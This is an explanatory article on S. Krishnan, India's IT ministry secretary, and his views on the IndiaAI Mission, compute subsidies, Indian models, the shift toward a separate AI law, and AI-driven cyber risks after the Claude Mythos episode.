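# S. Krishnan on India's approach to AI governance and safety

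## Who is S. Krishnan, and what is the IndiaAI Mission meant to do?

S. Krishnan is an Indian civil servant who has been Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) since 2023. The ministry leads the central government's work on artificial intelligence. Krishnan joined the Indian Administrative Service, the corps that supplies most of India's senior officials, in 1989, and headed the industries department of the southern state of Tamil Nadu before moving to MeitY. He has become one of the main public voices on Indian AI policy, and has changed his position on its central question, whether AI needs a separate law. Until January 2026 he said that existing laws were enough, but in July 2026 he said that the time had probably come for a separate one. The ministry funds AI through the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power, datasets, Indian models, skills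 and safety research.

### What a Secretary can decide

A secretary is the most senior civil servant in an Indian ministry and serves under an elected minister, in this case Ashwini Vaishnaw. The secretary's staff draft bills, write the detailed rules under an Act, issue advisories to companies and run spending programmes. The minister approves what goes out in the ministry's name, the Cabinet decides on bills and large programmes, and only Parliament can pass a law. Krishnan's views on an AI law are therefore advice, though his staff would write the draft. Vaishnaw followed this division of labour on 8 October 2026, when he said he would "request the department" to produce a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation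 paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had still not published it two months later.

Krishnan described the ministry's remit in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of a conversation held by the Washington think tank on 8 December 2025. MeitY is responsible for the electronics industry, from semiconductors to mobile phones, and for cybersecurity and internet governance. It also administers the Information Technology Act, through which it regulates social media. An emerging technologies division handles AI, while other ministries handle telecommunications and broadcasting. Asked whether MeitY was the regulator, the investor or the promoter of AI, Krishnan said it saw itself "primarily as a promoter" and as a facilitator between companies, universities and research bodies. He contrasted this with the older ministries,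 which mainly regulate a sector or run schemes for it. He added that MeitY does "some regulation" too, so the same ministry is responsible for both growing the industry and writing its rules.

Other parts of government have a say. Krishnan named the Principal Scientific Adviser, the departments for science, education and skills, and the ministries that would use AI, such as health and agriculture. The prime minister's office and the Cabinet office oversee the work directly.

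MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an office memorandum dated 13 April 2026, formally established a group headed by Vaishnaw to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators. The Secretary of MeitY is its "member convener", and its members also include the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, three other secretaries and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The group is to study emerging risks and the need for legal amendments, develop India's position on AI governance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" according to how ready the data, skills, law and labour market are.

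Krishnan also chairs a smaller expert committee that advises the group. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), issued the same day, lists "Secretary, MeitY" as chairperson. Two of the other five seats go to academics, B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The remaining three go to industry bodies: NASSCOM for software, DSCI for data security and MAIT for hardware. Consumer groups and civil society have no seat. Chairing the committee and convening the group it advises give Krishnan considerable influence, though he has no final vote on any decision. The minister approved both memoranda.

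### Subsidising the user of computing power

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years, which Krishnan put at about $1.25 billion at CSIS. The largest share pays for computing power, meaning time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

To get more GPUs into the country, the government subsidises their use. Private companies buy the chips and sell time on them at a contracted price, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students. Krishnan told CSIS that the government had also considered paying part of the cost of building data centres, but decided that this would be "a limiting factor". The ministry holds an auction in which the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate. In the first round it signed up ten companies to supply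 18,693 GPUs, 12,896 of them Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). By February 2026 the total had passed 38,000.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month, Krishnan put the Indian price of compute at around $0.65 per GPU hour and the international price at $2.50 to $3. In remarks carried by Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, he called this both "nearly one-third" and "roughly one-fourth" of the global cost. By his figures, it is about a quarter (26% of $2.50, 22% of $3). The "one-third" may have come from the rupee price, which PIB, the government's press office, gave as Rs 65 an hour. At the exchange rate implied by the Mission's $1.25 billion figure, that is $0.78, or 26% to 31% of the international price.

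Either way, the comparison makes the scheme look slightly better than it is, because it sets a subsidised price against a commercial one. Business Standard reported that the average winning bid over the first three rounds was nearly Rs 115 an hour, which suggests that the government covers a bit over two-fifths of the cost. The average also covers very different chips. An H100 went for around Rs 140, while an official gave Rs 57 as an example for Intel's older Gaudi 2. Krishnan did not specify a chip. Even so, Rs 140 is about $1.70 at the same exchange rate, so Indian researchers appear to be getting a bargain.

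Fewer of them have used it than one would expect from the size of the pool. On 22 July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the Mission had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Spread across 38,000 GPUs, that is 245 hours per chip, or about ten days of continuous running. This figure indicates scale, not the rate of use, since projects draw their hours over months and the companies can have other customers. If the government had paid the full average bid price for all those hours, it would have spent about Rs 107 crore, or about 1% of the Mission's outlay.

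In October an official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The suppliers had asked to sell their capacity to customers anywhere in the world, and the government agreed, to keep them profitable until Indian demand picked up. The ministry also changed the terms of its next auction, for 10,000 more GPUs. It will now buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it to applicants as they apply.

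The five-year purchase is a bigger change than it sounds because it moves much of the risk of idle machines from suppliers to the state. Krishnan had said in February that "we have underwritten the market". In an undated interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, he said that the government assured demand by committing to procurement and was resolving "some issues raised by the industry". But if suppliers needed permission to look for customers abroad, the earlier rounds had left much of that risk with them.

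Expansion has also been slower than the minister announced. On 17 February 2026 Vaishnaw said 20,000 more GPUs would be added "in the coming weeks", according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). Bizz Buzz reported that installation would take up to six months. Eight months later the ministry was still preparing to bring in 10,000. In one exception to the ministry's rule of leaving the hardware to private firms, the government has ordered a high-performance AI system of around 1.1 exaflops (a billion billion calculations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

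### Why Krishnan wants Indian models

India could have skipped building models and focused on applications that use free, openly published foreign ones. Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that people were still debating this when the government designed the Mission, so it deliberately launched the model-building part later. The consensus was to keep using open models and also build Indian ones.

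His argument for the second half of that is partly cultural. He told CSIS that a model trained on too little Indian data, in too few Indian languages, will be biased in the sense that it misses what is specific to the country. India generates plenty of data, but he called getting enough of it into usable form "a crucial challenge". The Mission is addressing this with AIKosh, a shared platform that held 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026, according to PIB.

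The other part of the case is that Krishnan does not want India to rely on models from a single country. In August 2026 he extended this to "strategic autonomy" for the whole AI supply chain. Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) described a policy of building capability at home and diversifying suppliers while staying inside trusted international networks. This falls some way short of self-sufficiency, as it must, because the GPUs come from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. By December 2026 he was applying the same argument to robotics, where he wanted India to develop its own products and not just support innovations created elsewhere, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

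Officials had promised an Indian foundation model, a large general model that others can build on, by February 2026. By July the government had chosen 20 proposals for support, and Vaishnaw had given Parliament a list of results: language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) from the start-up Sarvam AI, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI, and multilingual models from BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. Avataar AI had added a video model in June. India had therefore launched the promised foundation model by July at the latest.

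Krishnan has set a harder test, though, saying that an Indian foundation model could not exist in isolation and would have to compete globally on technology, usability, performance and price. When Choudhury and Tripathi put it to him that India still had no globally competitive foundation model, he did not dispute it, and said he expected an Indian model to emerge "in the near future". The lists given to Parliament do not compare Indian models with foreign ones, so they do not show whether any Indian model passes this test.

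He sounded surer at the launch of Avataar's video model, Varya, on 12 June 2026. He told those who say model-making cannot succeed in India that Varya "shows that it can actually be done", and that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature". The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) also carried the company's own figures, which were 14 billion parameters and video generation 27 times faster and 27 times cheaper than that of unnamed rivals. The launch shows that an Indian firm can build such a model, but it does little to support the claim that India won't be second to anybody.

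Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, but the government may take a small stake in a company it subsidises. In June 2026 it was set to take 1% to 2% of the AI startup Sarvam in return for subsidised computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion.

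### Applications, frugality and the critics

Krishnan has consistently said that he thinks India can win in AI applications, rather than in chips or models. He told CSIS that computing power and a country's own model are not worth much "unless there's an application which somebody actually uses". His favourite example is lending to street vendors. Banks rarely lend to them because they have no financial records and a small loan costs too much to assess. India's digital payment system now records their sales, and an AI model could use that data to estimate the risk at very little cost. In July 2026 he applied the same argument to companies, saying that investment in models was growing fast while companies everywhere were slow to use AI. The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India's goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026) reported his hope that the Indian technology centres of multinational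 firms would fill the gap.

If the value of AI lies in its use, it makes sense to spend as little as possible on the computing power and models behind it. Krishnan presents India's shared GPUs and inexpensive local models as proof that a poorer country can do this.

The Mission has planned more AI applications than it has delivered. In July and August 2026, the government told Parliament that there were 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, with 62 prototypes and 20 solutions deployed in public bodies. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data & AI Labs* (2026) reported 543 approved training labs; Vaishnaw had told Parliament a week earlier that 27 were in place. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, was still "being established".

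Low spending has drawn the most official criticism. ThePrint reported a parliamentary committee's finding that the Mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25, against a revised estimate of Rs 173 crore. In 2025–26 it had spent Rs 256.86 crore by December, against Rs 800 crore for the full year. Total spending was therefore under 3% of the Mission's outlay 21 months into a five-year programme. The Rs 800 crore had been cut from Rs 2,000 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). For 2026–27 the finance ministry allotted Rs 1,000 crore, half the original figure for the year before, which Business Standard attributed to the poor spending record. Das and Aryan reported in *Push for more AI funds* (2025) that infrastructure providers were asking for a Mission twice the size, which the ministry was not considering.

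Krishnan came closest to replying in his interview with Choudhury and Tripathi. He said the Mission was a catalyst, meant to focus attention on what needed to happen, and that "in that sense, it has succeeded". He also called its approach to infrastructure relatively capital-light. This defence has some merit, because a scheme that pays only when somebody rents a GPU will spend slowly at first. But the ministry knew the design when it drew up its estimates, and spending still fell almost nine-tenths short of the first year's revised figure.

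Another criticism is that the Mission funds the wrong things. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution that puts computing subsidies at over 40% of the Mission's allocation. Sahdev argues that computing power gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that a GPU is nearly worthless within about eight years, while good data in India's many languages will not appear unless somebody pays for it. Krishnan agrees at least that such data is lacking. On computing power, he told CSIS that India had to build capacity "really quickly so that we don't fall behind". That is a fair answer if people are waiting to use the machines, but the October reports of weak demand support Sahdev's argument. The new auction terms make the issue more important, because if the winning bids fix a price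 for all five years, the government will still be paying 2026 rates in 2031 for chips that others could by then rent for much less.

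## Why did Krishnan oppose a separate AI law, and what changed in 2026?

Krishnan opposed a separate AI law mainly because he thought it would slow the industry that the IndiaAI Mission is paying to build. From 2023 until January 2026, he argued for light-touch regulation, which means relying on existing law and voluntary standards and adding new rules only where they are needed to address a harm. He never ruled out a later law.

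### The case for waiting

In his earliest argument, on 7 December 2023, Krishnan told an industry forum that India would treat AI as it had treated IT services in the 1990s, when the government let the industry grow with little interference. *AI regulations will ideally be light touch, though harm is concerning* (Das, 2023) quoted him as saying that in AI "the positives outweigh the negatives". The precedent is good for growth but weaker on harm, because a company writing payroll software for an American client could do little damage to the Indian public, while anyone with a phone can now fake a video of an Indian politician.

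In 2024 Krishnan added that regulating late had an advantage, because India could study other countries' laws and learn from their mistakes, but he did not say how India would know when it had learned enough. He still spoke of AI regulation as something that would come, and a junior minister had promised a draft framework by that July. Inc42's *India's AI Regulations Won't Deter Innovation* (2024) reported that he wanted to follow the government's approach to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) of 2023, which he thought had balanced innovation against the protection of "vital interests".

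By late 2025, Krishnan's main argument was that India already had the laws it needed. He told CSIS on 8 December that existing legal frameworks could deal with deepfakes and data privacy, and that in some other areas it was "a little premature to legislate". Eight days later he said that India already had many laws and that "my own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law" unless there was no alternative. In the same speech, reported in The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, he said that "under no circumstances" did the government want to get in the way of innovation.

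Krishnan gave little evidence that a separate AI law would hurt innovation, and some people outside government doubted it. One scholar interviewed for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study by the think tank Carnegie India (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), called the argument a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies.

He also told CSIS that social media companies had often complied voluntarily, and that the government could build on this record with AI. In February 2026 he said the government's blocking orders amount to less than 0.1% of what platforms remove under their own guidelines, which seems to support him. The figure shows that platforms remove a great deal, but not that they remove the worst material. In mid-2026 investigators found paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms, and MeitY sent the company a notice. Researchers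 reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing after the first investigation, according to Nadkarni (2026), in the August edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column by an executive at the Indian IT company Persistent Systems.

Krishnan did not rule out regulation. On 5 November 2025 he said it was "not the priority today", but that "if the need arises" the government "will not be found wanting", according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. He did not say what would count as a need.

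### What the AI Governance Guidelines recommend

He was speaking at the release of the AI Governance Guidelines, a set of non-binding principles and recommendations. A committee under B. Ravindran of IIT Madras wrote them, after the ministry had received about 650 public comments. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists seven principles:

- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
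- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third of these is close to a summary of Krishnan's own view.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", but needed to enforce its existing laws consistently. BestMediaInfo's *MeitY's new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework* also described proposals for graded liability, a coordinating group, an expert committee and a safety institute that would test AI systems and develop standards. Sector regulators would govern the uses of AI, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology itself.

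The action plan has three stages. In the short term the government should set up the new bodies, develop a framework suited to India and suggest legal amendments. In the medium term it should publish common standards, amend laws, start a system for reporting AI incidents and pilot regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. In the long term it should draft new laws as risks and capabilities develop. Krishnan said at the launch, correctly, that the report supported the government's view that there was no need to rush, but the plan also included new laws eventually.

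### Which law covers which harm

Krishnan's argument depends on existing laws covering the harms he named, which were deepfakes, misuse of personal data and the use of copyrighted work to train models. These laws cover each harm only in part.

For deepfakes, he pointed to the Information Technology Act and the rules under it. Section 79 of the Act gives online platforms "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain duties. The ministry's main way to make platforms comply is the threat of losing this protection. That threat works reasonably well against a site that hosts a deepfake, but it is less clear what happens to the company whose chatbot made the deepfake. On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an "intermediary", the category Section 79 protects, depends on the service and what it does, according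 to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A lawyer had told Mohanty and Sahu in 2024 that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin".

Courts have filled some of the gap. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred defendants from using AI to exploit the name, voice and image of the film star Allu Arjun. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a Union minister. The judges also asked why platforms had no effective process for dealing with clearly abusive material, which left victims having to go to court. Existing law covers deepfakes, but a film star or a minister can use it much more easily than most people can.

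The DPDP Act was not fully in force when Krishnan cited it. He told CSIS that it would take effect in stages over 18 months. Its last provisions apply from 13 May 2027, according to the July edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026). In February 2026 the ministry was asking companies whether it could shorten the 18-month period.

Copyright law is the least settled of the three. In December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted material. It proposed a new "hybrid" licensing system, according to Mondaq's *Techticker Issue 73* (2025). The proposal suggests that the existing Copyright Act had not settled the question. A second paper was due by February 2026, but the government's AI and copyright committee had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times'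 *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its case against OpenAI, provisionally finding that the Act's fair-dealing exception allowed OpenAI to store ANI's work for training.

None of these laws, as Krishnan described them, requires a developer to test a model before releasing it. They cover what goes into a model and how people use its output, but not what the model can do. On 19 December 2025 the government published the Press Information Bureau release *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Its title overstates the position, because non-binding guidelines cannot stop a company from deploying anything. Banking has come closer to a real check. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance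 on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI from outside suppliers. The guidance would apply to the banks that use a model, but would not require its developer to test it.

### Where the ministry was stricter

MeitY did once try to control the release of AI models while Krishnan was Secretary. In March 2024 it issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get the government's permission before launching "under-tested" or "unreliable" models in India and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. After strong objections from industry, the ministry replaced it with an advisory that did not require permission. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had influenced the original advisory and that it was not MeitY's own idea. That may be true, but the official was anonymous and had a reason to distance the ministry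 from a failure.

The episode matters more now because the ministry has proposed giving its advisories legal force. Draft rules that were open for comment until 7 May 2026 would require platforms to comply with MeitY's advisories, directions and codes of practice or risk losing safe harbour, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis. The ministry could then impose something like the March 2024 advisory without going to Parliament. It was already moving in this direction by mid-2026, when it asked WhatsApp to hold back a new username feature in India and gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under Section 79. Nadkarni noted that the case had raised questions about whether safe harbour was becoming a way of approving products before launch.

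The ministry's other strict measure, a February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules, is still in force. It requires labels on synthetic content, meaning audio, images or video that a computer has made or altered to appear real. Platforms must also attach traceable metadata and use technical measures against unlawful AI content. When a court or competent authority flags such content, platforms have three hours to remove it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). They previously had 24 to 36 hours. The ministry later proposed that labels on video stay visible throughout.

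Krishnan defended the labels in an interview with The Hindu the week before the AI Impact Summit. "We all have a right to know" whether what we see is artificial, he said in LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026), and he called labelling a minor requirement that was technically fairly easy to meet. Companies had raised problems during the consultation, and the ministry had exempted special effects in films and automatic enhancement by smartphone cameras. In January he had said that the duties would fall on the makers of AI tools and on social media platforms, both of which are large firms with the technical skill to comply.

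Krishnan defended the three-hour deadline by arguing that a post can do all its damage within 24 to 36 hours, and that most companies had needed only an hour or two to take content down. Their speed is good evidence that three hours is technically possible, but it doesn't show whether the orders were right. A platform that has three hours to act and could lose its legal immunity has little reason to question an order. The interviewer pointed out that the shorter deadlines applied to all content, not just AI content, so their effect on speech goes well beyond deepfakes.

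Another journalist at the event, Suhasini Haidar, objected that people in government were putting out AI videos that incited violence, and asked what MeitY's responsibility was. Krishnan replied that government blocking was a tiny share of all removals and that "we act on what material is brought before us". This did not address her objection about material that officials have no wish to bring before the ministry.

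Both measures fit Krishnan's claim that existing law is flexible. They also show how much the ministry can do by changing rules and advisories, with less scrutiny than a bill would get.

### From "adequate" to "the time has come"

On 20 January 2026, Krishnan still thought it was too early for an AI Act. He said India would not have one "tomorrow, or in the next session of Parliament", according to *AI labelling rules nearing finalisation, says IT Secretary S. Krishnan*, another article from The Hindu, carried by LexisNexis. He thought the existing tools were adequate "right now" but that India might need an Act in future.

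Vaishnaw, the minister, was the first to change position publicly. On 11 June he told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Nadkarni thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance, but noted that the change might be part of a long-planned revision of the IT Act.

Krishnan followed on 3 July at a cybersecurity event in Delhi, saying the ministry had so far used the IT Rules and other existing provisions, "but now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, quoted him as saying that existing law had been adequate for "our initial concerns", but that "we may need to make a new law". He gave no date for a bill. On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting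 interested groups and drafting.

Krishnan gave his fullest explanation in an interview, which Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported on 19 July. He said the US had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models" (the most capable general models). He said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", with guardrails that AI platforms must follow but that did not stifle innovation. India had been comparing notes with the EU and others, he said, and drafting would take some time.

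The American example shows that opinion in Washington had changed, but not that Indian law had a gap. US limits on access govern who may use the most powerful models and have little to do with deepfakes or copyright. Krishnan did not name a specific harm that Indian law had failed to cover. The most likely candidate is cyberattacks, given where he spoke on 3 July and a Reserve Bank deputy governor's remark a month earlier that the government was occupied with models in the class of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

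Krishnan said he was acting on his earlier reservation that a law might be needed. He told reporters that he and his minister had both said they would look at regulation "when the time is right", and that "it appears that the time is getting right". He had indeed allowed for a law in 2024, in November and December 2025, and in January 2026. But he had stated no test for when one would be needed, so his reservation was compatible with any decision at any date. He did change his mind, or at least his public position, on whether existing law was adequate. In January he judged that it was, and less than six months later he thought that it probably was not.

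It is hard to tell whether Krishnan changed his own mind or followed the minister. By July the minister had wanted a law for three weeks, and a secretary could hardly keep arguing against one in public. The July statements are therefore better evidence of the ministry's policy than of Krishnan's own opinion. He also kept some of his earlier arguments. He still warned about harm to innovation, and he was still learning from other countries, but now to write a law.

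Some people had wanted a separate AI law much sooner. In 2024, Mohanty and Sahu found one group of lawyers who thought India needed one for the unintended effects of AI, and an official involved in AI policy who said MeitY was "not doing enough". Microsoft had called for new laws aimed at highly capable foundation models. But they were in a minority. None of the industry representatives in the study supported a standalone law, and one warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". Most people from civil society also opposed a comprehensive law for the time being, although the academics among them thought existing laws were poorly suited to AI's new risks. Some academics feared that heavy rules would cut off their own access to AI systems for research. Krishnan's earlier position was therefore close to the consensus at the time, which already included support for some new rules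 for high-risk uses.

### The missing consultation paper

On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills and form the basis for AI regulation, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). He also said that a law alone could not regulate AI, and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach combining legal rules with technical tools. Prokerala reported that industry would have to take main responsibility for dealing with the risks. On 23 October, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

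Hindustan Times reported that by 6 December the paper was about a month overdue, and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. Krishnan had said something similar in July, when he called it a challenge to design a law that keeps pace with the technology. The ministry's reason is not very convincing for a consultation paper. Companies release new models every few months, so there will always be a recent development to wait for. Because a consultation paper isn't binding, the ministry could publish one now and revise its proposals as the models change.

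## Which AI risks does Krishnan take seriously, and what is the IndiaAI Safety Institute for?

The advances in AI models that MeitY blamed for its late consultation paper also changed which risks Krishnan talked about. In late 2025 he spoke mostly about white-collar jobs and AI models' poor coverage of India. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and cyberattacks became his most urgent concern. The IndiaAI Safety Institute mostly funds research on other problems, such as bias, privacy and deepfakes.

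### Bias and data leaving the country

Krishnan described bias to CSIS in December 2025 as a shortage of Indian data and languages. The term usually also covers unfair treatment of groups of people. A model trained entirely on Indian text would avoid the bias Krishnan described but could still repeat Indian prejudices about caste, religion or women.

Krishnan is concerned that Indians who use foreign AI services send their data abroad. In undated remarks about Chinese AI platforms, he said the government was closely watching the use of large language models and was considering a rule requiring AI models to be stored in India. He also expected the DPDP Act to reduce leaks of personal data.

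Local storage is a good solution for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as several Chinese companies do. Anybody can run such a model on an Indian server and keep the data there. A closed model can be hosted in India only if its developer agrees. In May 2026 the government was pressing Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Officials argued that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI that runs abroad. Hosting Claude in India would help with jurisdiction, but it would not stop an attacker in another country from using the same model against an Indian bank.

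Foreign software can also do harm without taking any data. Kumar reported that in July 2026 the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to shut down battery-powered vehicles remotely. The apps were not AI models, but a rule about where data is stored would not have prevented the misuse.

### White-collar jobs

Krishnan has openly warned that AI threatens office work. At a conclave of the industry body FICCI, probably in late 2025, he said that earlier industrial revolutions had automated manual work and that "people who work with their minds" now faced the greatest risk. Outlook Business' *AI poses highest risk to white-collar jobs, focus must be on upskilling* also quoted his warning that companies might take the early gains and forget the long-term problems. He still expected new jobs to far outnumber the lost ones, provided people retrained.

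He gave his reasons to CSIS on 8 December 2025 and to reporters later that month. White-collar jobs make up a smaller share of employment in India than in the West, so AI threatens a smaller share of workers. Most of India's white-collar jobs are in science and technology, which he counted as an advantage. Small, highly skilled teams can build models, but adapting AI to a particular sector takes many trained people. Bizz Buzz's *India at lower risk of AI-led job disruptions* (2025) quoted him as saying that this "is what India has to offer to the world". At CSIS he cited India's smaller share of white-collar jobs to explain why only 19% of Indians told the Pew Research Center that AI worried them more than it excited them, compared with 50% of Americans.

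The share is small, but in a very large workforce it is still a lot of people, and they hold the jobs that Indian graduates most want. The concentration of these jobs in technology could make things worse, because writing code is one of the things AI does best. Indian IT firms had told the ministry that many coding and programming jobs were "difficult to sustain" because a bot could do them, Krishnan told The Hindu in February 2026. The firms expected work in deploying AI to replace those jobs, though many of their current employees would have to retrain for it. They were not neutral on the question, since their business depends on clients continuing to need Indian staff.

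Krishnan has offered few numbers. He told The Hindu that a NITI Aayog study showed that some routine coding jobs would go and that India could create many more, but he gave no figure for either. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) includes a forecast of 4.7 million new technology jobs by 2027. The forecast does not subtract the jobs that AI will destroy, so it cannot show a net gain. The same report, presented to Parliament in March 2026, gives an estimate of what AI will add to India's GDP "by 2025", so its forecasts deserve some caution.

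Much therefore depends on retraining. The IndiaAI Mission set aside Rs 882.94 crore for skills, about 8.5% of its outlay, but that money is for producing more AI graduates and funding laboratories that teach the basics in smaller cities. For programmers who already have jobs, Krishnan pointed to a separate scheme, FutureSkills Prime. A study by the software industry body NASSCOM, which Nadkarni described in August 2026, suggests that much training is still needed. It classed nearly 70% of India's early-career technology workers as proficient with AI but only about 23% as "AI-native", a higher standard that Nadkarni linked to the judgement needed to build and supervise AI systems.

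Krishnan's own claim had become more modest by then. In August 2026 he said he did not believe AI would be "entirely labour-replacing", and that India could build applications for the rest of the world "if we play this right". Few people would dispute either statement, and neither is a forecast that India will gain more jobs than it loses.

### "Still far off"

In the same February conversation with The Hindu, a journalist asked Krishnan about a popular comparison between AI in early 2026 and Covid in February 2020, when people had heard of a distant virus and were three weeks from having their lives upended. Krishnan was unconvinced. Giving the ministry's view, he said the practical utility of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, "remains uncertain", and that the agentic vision might come about but was "still far off". He thought smaller, specialised tools would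 do more good, such as models for a single sector or for analysing images.

That judgement now looks wrong. Less than three months later, his own ministry's cybersecurity agency warned that AI models could run multi-stage cyberattacks with very little human help. By late 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Krishnan may still be right about what is most useful to India. A small model that reads X-rays in a district hospital could easily do more for patients than a coding agent would, and the progress of agents doesn't change that. But he was wrong about how soon agents would arrive, which matters because a government that thinks they are far off has little reason to prepare for them.

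### The Claude Mythos episode

Claude Mythos changed the discussion in April 2026, when Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. It is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software first. The partners it named at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but no Indian company.

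By 17 April, the Indian financial firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company had already pressed Anthropic for early access to Mythos to look for holes in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The following week, Vaishnaw and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and regulators to discuss the cyber threat. OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) recorded that no attack had taken place.

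On 26 April the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency under MeitY, issued a "high-severity" advisory. It named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 as models that could find unknown flaws, write the code to exploit them and conduct attacks with minimal human intervention. This would let less skilled criminals attack more targets at lower cost. Most of the recommended defences were standard, such as multi-factor authentication, secure backups and dividing networks into sealed-off parts. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reports a more demanding recommendation, that organisations fix critical flaws within 24 hours, because attackers with AI could exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery. Large banks may manage that. For small firms the agency suggested automatic updates and outside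 security services, which is realistic advice but leaves them dependent on how fast their suppliers work.

Two days later, at a conference on AI governance in Chennai, Krishnan called the combination of AI and cybersecurity a "very real threat" and said the government was talking to Anthropic, according to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a summary of The Hindu's report.

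The government began checking its systems without waiting for the model. In May, CERT-In and the IT companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among those testing sensitive banking and government software in a secure environment, and Infosys was looking for flaws in Finacle, its widely used banking software, Outlook Business reported. On 25 May, CERT-In followed its advisory with a longer blueprint, which the law firm Khaitan & Co described in *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026).

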